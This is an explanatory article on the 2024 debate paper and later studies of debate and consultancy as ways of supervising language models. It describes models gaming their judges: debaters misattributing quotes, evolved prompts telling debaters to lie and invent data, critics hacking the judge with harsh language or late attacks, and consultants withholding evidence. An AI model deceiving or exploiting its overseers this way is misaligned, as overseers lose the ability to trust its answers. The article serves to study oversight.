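# "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers": the 2024 experiment, its title claim and later tests

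## What the paper asked and how the experiment worked

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* is a paper on how to supervise large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Akbir Khan, John Hughes, Dan Valentine and seven co-authors wrote it. They worked at University College London, the speech-recognition company Speechmatics, the AI developer Anthropic, the research-training programme MATS and the safety organisations Redwood Research and FAR AI. They first posted the paper in February 2024, and it won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July.

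Khan and colleagues asked whether a weaker judge can tell if a stronger model's answer is correct when nobody has an answer key. Most methods for making language models behave well rely on people to label good answers, and the researchers expected people to become less able to do this as models came to know more than them. As a remedy, they tested debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The questions were about stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, against 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers.

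In this experiment, calling the judge "weaker" means only that it lacks the story. The judge may otherwise be just as capable as the debaters. In the main test with LLM judges, GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, filled every role.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer or check alone. In the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gave the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is right, so they cannot give the AI useful feedback on it.

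*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second AI as an opponent. The two agents each state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and that agent wins while the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that is true, an agent that plays many games against a copy of itself should learn that honesty wins.

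Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to argue that a limited judge could cope. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them, but if Alice must also give the count for each half of the range, Bob can point to a half where her count is wrong. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on, until they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge restricted to quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE (roughly, whatever a computer can solve with modest memory and unlimited time). With a single agent, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. They offered this as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and trained models do not play perfectly. In their one experiment,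 agents revealed single pixels from images of handwritten digits to a simple classifier.

The 2018 proposal was a way of training models: debates supply the training signal, and afterwards the model can simply answer. Khan and colleagues instead prompted finished models to argue and measured how well judges did. Their experiment therefore bears on whether the signal would be any good, and only indirectly on what a model would learn from it. Their judges also read the whole exchange, whereas the 2018 version narrows it to one checkable point. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports later work that did train debaters.

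### The record before 2024

Early tests of debate with people went badly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for the right and wrong answers to questions about long stories, and to back each argument with snippets of text. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds with the story and this material. The snippets made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

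Perhaps the problem was that the writers never answered each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments and allowed judges up to five minutes per question. Under the milder of two incentives to abstain when unsure, judges were right about 75% of the time without arguments and 72% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both studies, judges could look at the story, if only briefly, so they did not have to rely on the debate alone.

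Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge entirely. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue and to judge. They also introduced consultancy, the comparison that later studies adopted, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. With human experts, judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead, debate lost its advantage, with accuracy at 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 argued poorly. It kept repeating quotes it had already used, and as a consultant it was so unconvincing when defending the wrong answer that judges did better than when it defended the right one.

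Ansh Radhakrishnan, a co-author of the ICML paper, reported early training experiments in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023). Two copies of Anthropic's Claude 2 each wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, and reinforcement learning rewarded each copy according to how strongly a judge model favoured its side. The debaters became more convincing, and the accuracy of a judge model trained alongside them rose from 73.1% to 77.7% on held-out questions. The accuracy of a judge that saw no arguments stayed near 67%. But Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, the link that the 2024 paper's title asserts.

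### One debate, step by step

As in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters have the story and the judge does not. The papers call this information asymmetry, but hidden text is a simpler name. One of Khan and colleagues' sample transcripts is about a science-fiction story with characters named Eddie and Teena. The question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. In both candidate answers, she is Eddie's friend and neighbour and goes on a hike with him. In the correct answer, they go prospecting, find no trace of radioactivity and have lunch. In the wrong one, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

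Each debater receives the story, the question and an answer to defend. The instructions for the two debaters are nearly identical and don't indicate which answer is correct. Before each argument, the model plans in a scratchpad that nobody else sees. It is advised to set the scene in the first round for someone who has not read the story, then to attack the opponent's case in the next round, and then to answer the opponent's attack. Each argument can be up to 150 words long. Both debaters write at the same time, so neither can respond to the other until the following round.

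In round one, the debater with the correct answer quotes Eddie insisting that there must be uranium nearby and then suggesting that they eat their sandwiches and go home. The opponent quotes Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive, and claims he told Teena this on the hike. In round two, the first debater objects that the explanation comes later, over dinner, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. The opponent quotes another passage of Eddie explaining physics. By round three, the opponent has seen the objection but has no passage that places the lesson on the hike, so it argues instead that Teena keeps learning throughout the story and the timing hardly matters. The human judge concluded that the isotope talk seemed to have happened at dinner and chose the correct answer with 85% confidence.

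To keep debaters from inventing evidence, a program checks their quotes against the story. Debaters mark each quote with tags, as in Radhakrishnan's work, and the program looks for the same string of words in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. Human judges see verified quotes in green and quotes that fail the check in yellow. Passages in ordinary quotation marks also count as unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes, but LLM judges believed invented quotes as readily as real ones until the researchers rewrote the judge's prompt.

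The check confirms only that the quoted words are in the story, not who says them or when. In another printed debate, about what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier, the debater arguing for the wrong answer attributed one of the narrator's lines to Paul. The honest debater pointed this out but never quoted enough of the surrounding dialogue to prove it. The judge saw the whole quote highlighted and leaned towards the wrong answer, at 55%.

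### Interactive debate and consultancy

In interactive debate, the judge may also comment or ask either debater questions after every round except the last, and both debaters see what the judge wrote.

In consultancy, one model argues for its assigned answer over three rounds without an opponent, and the judge asks questions between rounds. Each argument can be up to 300 words, twice the limit for a debater, so that both kinds of transcript have the same 900-word limit and debate doesn't gain an advantage just by giving the judge more to read. With LLM judges, the researchers ran every question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one. With human judges, they assigned the side at random. Human judges either read a finished dialogue in which GPT-4-Turbo asks the questions (static consultancy) or ask the questions themselves (interactive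 consultancy).

Khan and colleagues remark that a lone consultant could easily find convincing quotes for either answer to the Teena question. In another transcript, the question is why nobody in a small town has heard of Haron Gorka. He is a visitor from another star, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. The judge guessed the truth and asked about it directly, but the consultant left out the passages that would have confirmed it, and the judge chose the false-name answer with 55% confidence.

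Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its output. Raters who cannot tell true from false will reward whatever sounds true. But a consultant sets out to defend a falsehood half the time, which an ordinary assistant does not, and Michael and colleagues acknowledged that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time. Outperforming consultancy therefore shows only that a method is better than a deliberately bad adviser.

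Two further conditions give a naive baseline and a rough ceiling for judge accuracy. The baseline is the accuracy of a judge who sees only the question and the answers. The ceiling comes from an "expert judge", a model that can read the full story.

### The questions

The questions come from QuALITY, a dataset of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues used only its science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books. The stories have a median length of about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). General knowledge doesn't help much in answering questions about invented worlds, and most of the stories are old enough that the judges were unlikely to have read them.

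The researchers selected questions from QuALITY using its records of how earlier readers had answered. They kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly and fewer than half of those with 45 seconds had. The readers with unlimited time also had to agree that the question was answerable and unambiguous, and to rate it, on average, as needing more than a trivial amount of context. The answer that the question's writer had marked as correct had to match the one the readers settled on. The researchers kept two of the four original options, the correct answer and the "best distractor", which was the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting.

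The filter suits debate because it leaves questions that are hard to answer at a glance but have a definite answer that a careful reader can find in the text. The tempting distractor also eased a practical problem. Models trained with RLHF tend to concede when told to defend something false, and a wrong answer with some support in the story gives them evidence to cite.

For LLM judges there were 400 questions from QuALITY's training set and 291 from its development set. People remember stories, so no human judge could meet the same one twice, and that left 200 usable questions, which the researchers divided into groups of 153 and 47. The final human test used the 47. (The paper's symbols for these groups change meaning between sections, and the counts are the safer guide.)

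### The models and their biases

The paper lists five models as debaters and consultants: GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and the open model Mixtral 8x7B. All but Claude 1.3 also served as judges. The researchers varied the debaters' skill without training them, mainly through best-of-N sampling. In this method, the debater generates N arguments and keeps the one that a model standing in for the judge rates most convincing. In the main comparisons, GPT-4-Turbo argued with N set to 16.

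Some LLM judges favour whichever answer comes first, or second, regardless of the arguments, and this bias could be mistaken for good judgment. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the answers swapped places, while remaining more than 98% confident. The researchers therefore had the LLM judge decide every debate twice, once in each order.

The researchers also had to control for length. When they pitted debaters writing 100, 200 and 300 words against one another, the GPT-4-Turbo judge favored the longer arguments, so an apparent gain in persuasiveness could simply reflect a higher word count. They asked debaters for about 100 words and rejected drafts outside the range of 70 to 150, shortening an overlong draft when too few acceptable ones remained.

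### From 30 recruits to 21 judges

The researchers recruited the human judges through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. Thirty fluent English speakers began with a week of practice on 24 questions, learning the correct answer after each. The practice questions were easy ones about articles from the magazine *Slate*, so that nobody would see answers from the hard set before the test.

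In the second week, the judges answered 24 hard science-fiction questions and were not told the correct answers. The researchers then dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, along with everyone whose written explanations they had rated as low quality. They did not select judges by accuracy because that would have required an answer key, which the experiment assumes is unavailable. Twenty-one people remained. The researchers later found that ranking the recruits by accuracy would have given much the same order.

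The 21 judges then played a calibration game to practise stating confidence that matched how often they were right. Over the next five weeks, the researchers held trial runs in which they changed prompts, models and word limits. In the final test, each judge worked through the 47 questions over four weeks. The protocols were rotated among the judges, who got no feedback on their results, and the test produced 953 judgments. In the experiment, judges gave each answer a probability in steps of five points, up to 95%. They could not choose 50%, so every judgment favoured one answer.

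## What the experiments found about accuracy and persuasiveness

Both human and LLM judges chose the correct answer more often after a debate than after a consultancy. The table shows judge accuracy when GPT-4-Turbo did the arguing, with N set to 16.

| What the judge had | LLM judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only (naive baseline) | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
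| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% |

Without help (the naive baseline), the LLM judge did no better than chance, and consultancy barely improved its accuracy. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the naive baseline and the judge's accuracy when it could read the story. These LLM figures come from the same 47 questions as the final human test. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 400 questions, and debate again beat consultancy with every judge model they tried.

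The naive human baseline of 60% comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate. The 89% for people who could read the stories for as long as they liked comes from the paper that introduced QuALITY. Khan and colleagues treat it as a minimum because they used only questions that all such readers had answered correctly. Michael and colleagues, who filtered the questions in a similar way, estimated the ceiling at about 92.5%. The results therefore do not show that debate judges did as well as people who had read the story.

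### The human judges

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The evidence for this was strong when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and weaker when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). The 953 judgements cover only 47 questions, so they provide much less evidence than 953 independent tests would. But in earlier trial runs, which used other questions and various prompts and models, accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92%, and debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy in every comparison.

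Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. LLM judges were slightly less accurate when they took part in the debate.

People also judged their own reliability better after debates than after consultancies. If anything, they were too cautious, whereas GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident as a judge. In static debate, human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. By subtraction, they were right on roughly three-quarters of the rest. Pooling several judges' verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98%.

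The judges made 161 mistakes, choosing the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 and noted the causes, often several for one mistake. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer chose its quotes badly, often leaving out a passage from the story that would have settled the question. In 26%, that debater did not properly answer its opponent, and in 25% the judge misread or overlooked something.

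Consultancy failed differently. In 74% of the mistakes, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. When a consultant produces no contrary evidence on request, the judge cannot tell whether it is hiding some or there is none to find.

Quotes seem to have mattered more than argument. In a test with LLM judges, Khan and colleagues removed either the quotes or the debaters' own prose. Judges did best with quotes alone, less well with the usual mixture, and worst with prose alone. The prose gave the debater defending the wrong answer an opportunity to mislead. The researchers kept it because it was more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotes.

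### The forced consultant

Debate's lead over consultancy means less if consultancy is a poor way to use an expert. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) call consultancy a likely weak baseline because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) make the same criticism in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and let their consultant defend its own answer instead.

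Roger (2024) gives the fullest version of the objection in *Open consultancy*. Roger's alternative is to let the expert choose which answer to defend, train it to be as convincing as possible, and accept its choice as the answer. If the best case for the truth is more convincing than the best case for the falsehood, an expert rewarded for convincing the judge will pick the truth, even if it would rather deceive. A judge in ordinary consultancy has a harder job, because it hears one case, for a side chosen at random, and has to decide whether that case is as good as a true one would be. Any noise in that decision lowers accuracy.

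*Open consultancy* gives a 70% probability that this method would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY if the expert were trained with reinforcement learning. Roger cited as partial evidence that the consultants in the 2024 paper were more convincing when they had the correct answer, even after the researchers had optimised them to persuade.

Khan, the paper's first author, disputed the premise in a reply to the post, arguing that how convincing an argument is depends on the setting in which the judge hears it. A lone expert could give a judge who isn't a mathematician a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational, or that it is irrational, and the judge might accept either. In a debate, the judge has to compare the two. If the false case is more convincing, an expert who wants to deceive will choose it every time, and open consultancy will do worse than a coin flip.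 Roger concedes this in the post, but adds that nobody who knew they were in that position should consult the expert at all.

Another researcher who had worked on these experiments defended the even split in the same discussion. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing, without supervising anything. When both protocols start from 50/50, the judge's accuracy reflects what it learned from the exchange. The researcher never intended forced consultancy to be a practical way to get answers, and thought open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the model also picks its side. This is a good defence of using consultancy for measurement.

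Kenton and colleagues compared open debate with open consultancy by reusing transcripts in which the model happened to be defending the answer it would have chosen itself. On reading tasks with hidden text, the model's own choice was correct 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy. But when the model had chosen wrongly, which is when supervision is most needed, judges caught the mistake much more often in open debate. Neither result settles Roger's prediction, which was about experts trained to convince.

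Another fix is to keep the assigned sides but show the judge a case for each answer, written by consultants who never see each other's work. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* calls this double consultancy and reports that it closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. In that experiment, at least, most of debate's advantage came from showing the judge both sides, and less came from the rebuttals.

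### Measuring persuasiveness

To test whether better debaters help the judge, Khan and colleagues needed a measure of skill that did not require knowing the correct answers, so they used the win rate, which is how often the judge picks a debater's answer. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides, and the researchers averaged the results. The debater that wins more than half the time is the more persuasive of the two.

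Judge accuracy would have been a misleading target because a model can raise it by debating worse. If a model gives up whenever it has to defend a false answer, the judge can easily pick the correct one, but the model's win rate falls because it loses all of those debates.

The researchers then converted win rates into Elo ratings. If two debaters have ratings E1 and E2, the predicted win rate of the first is

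1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

They chose the ratings that brought these predictions closest to the observed win rates, and set the rating of unoptimised Claude 2.1 to zero. Only differences between ratings are meaningful.

When the researchers combined the results from all their LLM judges, GPT-4-Turbo with N set to 16 had a rating of 141, which was 141 points above plain Claude 2.1. The formula converts that lead to a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−141/400)), or about 69%. This calculation is not in the paper.

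In self-play, two copies of one model debate each other, and judge accuracy is how often the copy with the correct answer wins. Khan and colleagues gave each model separate ratings for arguing the correct and the incorrect side. An accuracy of 76% means odds of 76 to 24, so the model's rating is about 200 points higher (400 × log10(76/24)) when it argues for the correct answer.

Accuracy in self-play and the advantage of holding the correct answer are therefore almost the same quantity in different units. The formula does not determine whether that advantage grows as debaters become more persuasive overall. If both sides improved equally, accuracy would not change.

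### The tournament

The researchers made 20 debaters out of four models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3) by varying how much they optimised each one's arguments. Their main method was best-of-N, which generates several drafts and keeps the one rated highest. A copy of GPT-4-Turbo that could not see the story stood in for the judge and rated each draft alongside a stock reply asserting that the opponent was wrong. Best-of-N can help a weak model a great deal, as GPT-3.5-Turbo using the best of 16 drafts beat the same model with a single draft 77% of the time.

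The researchers also tried critique-and-refinement, in which a critic model that can read the story writes several criticisms of a draft, another model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites its argument to address it. This improved on a plain draft, but less than best-of-N did. It also made debaters on the wrong side more likely to concede, since the critic may ask for evidence that isn't in the story.

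Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters using the Swiss system from chess, which matches players of similar standing in each round. They stopped after four rounds and 40 pairings, whereas a full tournament would have needed 190. Each pairing covered 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. To measure judge accuracy, they then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions.

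Judge accuracy correlated strongly with the debaters' ratings. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. The pattern held when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates, although these weaker judges were less accurate throughout. The paper's title is based on this result. However, the 20 debaters are not independent cases, because they come from only four models and the choice of model affected the ratings more than any optimisation did.

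### More persuasive consultants

With consultants, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as best-of-N made them more convincing, because those defending the wrong answer gained more than those defending the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for true answers and badly for false ones, so selection can improve the false arguments more.

Part of this decline follows from the design. A consultant that always convinces the judge produces an accuracy of exactly 50%, since it defends the wrong answer half the time. Even at a win rate of 75%, accuracy cannot exceed 75%, which the judge reaches by accepting every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. (Khan and colleagues added a point at 100% wins and 50% accuracy to their graph before drawing the trend line.) Debate has no such ceiling, because one of the two copies has to lose. The fall in consultancy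 reflects the effect of persuasion when a judge hears one randomly chosen side, and it is weaker evidence about advisers who choose what to say. The rise in debate is more informative because the design did not guarantee it.

### Where the trend weakens

Khan and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo's skill with best-of-N levelled off beyond N = 16, and suggest that the more random sampling they used at N = 32 may have contributed. The head-to-head results suggest that the slowdown began before N = 16. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, the N = 16 version won 50.4% of its debates against the N = 8 version and 50.5% against the N = 32 version.

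The gains also depend on which model selects the drafts. When the researchers replaced the selecting model with GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 without chat training, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate and the link between rating and accuracy weakened. They had not recalculated the ratings for these debaters, so some of the weakening may come from outdated ratings. Still, the result fits the idea that best-of-N partly tunes arguments to one particular judge.

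Longer debates did not help either. LLM judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell markedly after the second. A one-round debate contains no rebuttals, so it is much the same as double consultancy. Extra rounds did improve accuracy in ordinary consultancy, perhaps because asking questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant.

Kenton and colleagues found a weaker link between Elo rating and accuracy with a different set of models. On tasks with hidden text, stronger debaters led to higher accuracy, but over a narrower range and less consistently. Choosing the best of four drafts raised the debater's rating without significantly raising accuracy. Their selection method differed because the debater model itself picked the most persuasive draft.

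There is less evidence from human judges. Khan and colleagues showed them debates on 32 questions between weaker models, Claude 2.1 (N = 4, rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (N = 16, rated −60). Judges were less accurate with both than they had been with GPT-4-Turbo, which fits the trend. But their accuracy was almost the same with the two weaker debaters, even though the ratings differed by 139 points, more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. The ratings came from LLM judges, and people are evidently persuaded by different things.

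## Whether more persuasive debaters make answers more truthful

The title of the 2024 paper makes a general claim, and its main evidence is the tournament. Getting from the tournament to the title takes four premises:

1. In self-play, judge accuracy is simply how often the side with the correct answer wins.
2. Selecting arguments for the judge's approval helps the correct side more than the incorrect side.
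3. This continues under stronger optimisation and with other judges.
4. Models that learn from the judge's more accurate verdicts give more truthful answers themselves.

The first premise is true by definition, and it means that greater persuasiveness can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose a model's Elo rating is 100 points higher when it argues for the correct answer, which corresponds to a judge accuracy of 64%. Now suppose the model becomes 100 points more persuasive on average. If it gains 100 points on each side, accuracy stays at 64%. If it gains 150 when defending correct answers and 50 when defending incorrect ones, accuracy rises to 76%. If those gains are reversed, accuracy falls to 50%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

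The claim therefore depends on which side gains more, and Khan and colleagues found in their tournament that the correct side gained more. They tested the third premise only in part, with three LLM judges, modest amounts of best-of-N and a small human trial, and did not test the fourth. The "answers" in the title are the judge's choices between two given options, and no model learned from those choices. They nevertheless write in their discussion that optimising for persuasiveness "can lead to more truthful models".

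### The dispute over the title and abstract

When the researchers announced the paper online in 2024, one reader asked them to change "leads" in the title to "led", so that it described only the results of their experiments. The reader worried that people working on AI governance might see only the title and conclude that persuasive AI is good in general. Another reader defended the title, saying that titles have little room for caveats and often express ideas that their papers only partly support. But this reader thought the abstract was overstated, since it had room to mention that the result came from one dataset and from debaters who knew more than the judge. The researchers promised to add caveats.

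Khan and colleagues added caveats to their abstract in only one place, the PDF of the fourth and last version of their preprint, posted in July 2024. There, the sentence reporting that debate helps now begins "On the QuALITY comprehension task", and the abstract explains that the judges lack information but "are otherwise as capable". Neither phrase appears in the abstract in the conference proceedings or on the preprint's web page. Even in the PDF, the sentence about persuasiveness, which follows the one reporting that debate helps, has no caveat of its own.

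At least one later paper repeats the finding as a general claim. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) say the central result of this research is that optimising for persuasiveness improves a judge's ability to identify the truth. They explain the hidden-text arrangement just beforehand, but don't limit the finding to it. The title of *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* also generalises the finding, but less strongly. That study measured how accurately judges answered questions about short stories, and it did not optimise the debaters for persuasiveness. Two examples are too few to show that the general reading is common.

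### Models that argue badly for falsehoods

Irving and colleagues originally argued that selecting for the judge's approval favours the correct side because lying is harder than refuting a lie. A less encouraging explanation is that developers train chat models to be honest, so they argue poorly for answers they can identify as false. If so, the advantage might disappear with a deceptive model.

Khan and colleagues found that debaters and consultants often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer, and that small changes in wording could make them concede more often. Rewording part of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on a further 3% of questions. The problem was more serious on other datasets, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU, where the researchers could not find a prompt that fixed it.

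One reader raised a subtler version of the objection in the online discussion, arguing that even a model that never concedes may perform worse at a task it has been trained to avoid. The reader suggested using base models, which have had no chat training. The researchers agreed that this was a major limitation. They had tried the base version of GPT-4 as a debater, but it struggled to follow instructions. They also wanted to use a model trained only to be helpful, but no AI company offered access to one.

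Poor lying would explain why the correct side has an advantage, but it less easily explains why the advantage grows as debaters become more persuasive. When the same models served as consultants, arguing without an opponent, best-of-N helped the wrong side more, though the models were presumably just as reluctant to lie. This suggests that having an opponent matters. But most of the variation in persuasiveness came from differences between four models, and the more persuasive ones may also have had more honesty training, so the tournament cannot rule out poor lying as the reason the advantage grows.

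Accurate quotation probably accounts for some of the effect too. The stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes, while the weaker ones invented and repeated quotes more often. Being persuasive in this experiment therefore partly meant quoting the story accurately, which helps the side the story supports. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotes, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge could not tell.

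### Training debaters to win

Best-of-N can only choose among arguments a model already produces, whereas training can teach the model arguments it would almost never have produced otherwise, including tricks that work on a particular judge. In the online discussion, the researchers defended best-of-N as a reasonable approximation of a moderate amount of training. One of them expected that people who knew their judge was an LLM would try strange tactics, and would not have been surprised if these broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy.

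Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy from training debaters, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then debated copies of itself, writing two alternative speeches at each turn. For each speech, the researchers estimated how confident the judge would be in the model's side by the end of the debate, and they trained the model to prefer the speech with the higher estimate. The reward never depended on which answer was correct.

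The researchers had trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on earlier human verdicts to make its confidence more realistic and to stop it from agreeing too readily with a consultant. During the debater's training, its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy on 433 QuALITY questions rose by four percentage points (p < 10^-6). Training consultants in a similar way also made them more convincing, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

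The debaters seem to have learned more than how to persuade one particular judge. By the end of training, they were quoting almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants were quoting less and repeating themselves more. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the same contests without training it for the task. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants.

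Rebuttal seems to have added little. Across all stages of training, judges were right 77% of the time with debate and 75% with double consultancy, and they were as accurate after one round of debate as after two. The result also comes from a small debater model and a much more capable judge. The researchers describe the trend in Khan and colleagues' results as ambiguous for debaters at the level of GPT-4.

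### Evolving debate strategies

Reedi and colleagues left the models unchanged and evolved the instructions for how to argue. They started with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Qwen 2.5 models following these prompts debated QuALITY questions in a tournament. In each generation, the researchers removed the worse half of each family, and an LLM wrote variations on the remaining prompts. For comparison, they ran the same process with a score that rewarded pairs of prompts for helping the judge choose correctly.

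After 20 generations, the prompts evolved for persuasion usually did at least as well on new questions as those evolved for truth. The gap between their accuracy on the training questions and on the new ones was also smaller, by up to 13.94%. Elo rating and judge accuracy were strongly correlated (r = 0.892), which is consistent with the title of the 2024 paper. But this correlation comes from the smallest model and only ten test questions. It also includes a family of strategies that the researchers deliberately kept inept as a control, and such extreme cases tend to strengthen a correlation.

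In a run with 100 questions, rational strategies led at first, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. The deceptive family's starting prompts included "You lie" and "You invent data". A trick that works equally well for true and false answers raises a debater's rating without making the judge more accurate. Reedi and colleagues warn against optimising for persuasion alone because it can encourage deception.

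### From the judge's accuracy to the model's

These experiments all measure how well the judge chooses. A developer who trains a model by debate wants to know whether the model gives better answers afterwards, without an opponent or judge. Researchers cannot test this when they assign the debaters' answers, so later studies use proposer-critic debate, in which one model offers its own answer and another assesses or attacks it. The judge's verdict provides the reward, and the main measure is how often the proposer is correct.

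A judge can become less accurate while the proposer improves. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate training, notes that the judge's verdicts only have to be informative on average. For example, a harsh judge might accept 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 80% of the proposer's answers are correct, the judge is right only 42% of the time. But a correct answer is three times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one, so the proposer benefits from being right.

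The more serious risk is judge hacking, or winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. For example, a proposer might learn to sound authoritative, and its reward would rise while its accuracy fell. The critic can also hack the judge by making good answers look bad.

### Does the critic need to be persuasive?

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N instead of training, which takes more compute. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged them. The researchers could then strengthen the critic by favouring critiques that most reduced the judge's confidence, and the proposer by favouring solutions that best survived criticism. The 28 questions covered competitive programming, formal mathematical proofs and visual puzzles.

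Without a critic, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on the programming questions. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this and generally raised accuracy, but choosing stronger critiques made no measurable difference overall. The researchers call this inconclusive, because their estimates became noisier as they selected more strongly, and more demanding tests might reveal a benefit. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while looking for the most damaging critique mostly did not.

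On five of the ten programming questions, stronger critics did help, often by finding an input for which the solution failed. In one published example, though, the critic won with a partly wrong argument. The problem concerned a random walk on a tree, and the proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of steps needed to visit every point. The strong critic tested the formula on a tree with a centre and two outer points. It correctly said that the formula's answer of 6 was wrong, but it claimed that the right answer was 4, and the judge rejected the solution completely. The right answer is 5, since the walk takes one step to reach the first outer point and then four more on average to reach the other. (This calculation is not in Arcadia Alignment's report.)

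### Training the proposer and the critic

The most direct test of the fourth premise so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hard mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic learned to hack the judge.

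In the Wells experiment, a Qwen3 model played both proposer and critic, and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The proposer became more accurate during training and did better than one trained without a critic. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotive language. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution first and attack it at the end, when the proposer could no longer reply. The published results come from a single training run for each method. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen3 model could already solve most of the problems, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited how much it could reason.

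Kenton and colleagues chose problems that left more room for improvement. They trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both proposer and critic, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but, in this debate training, used them only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained one proposer without a critic and another directly on the correct answers.

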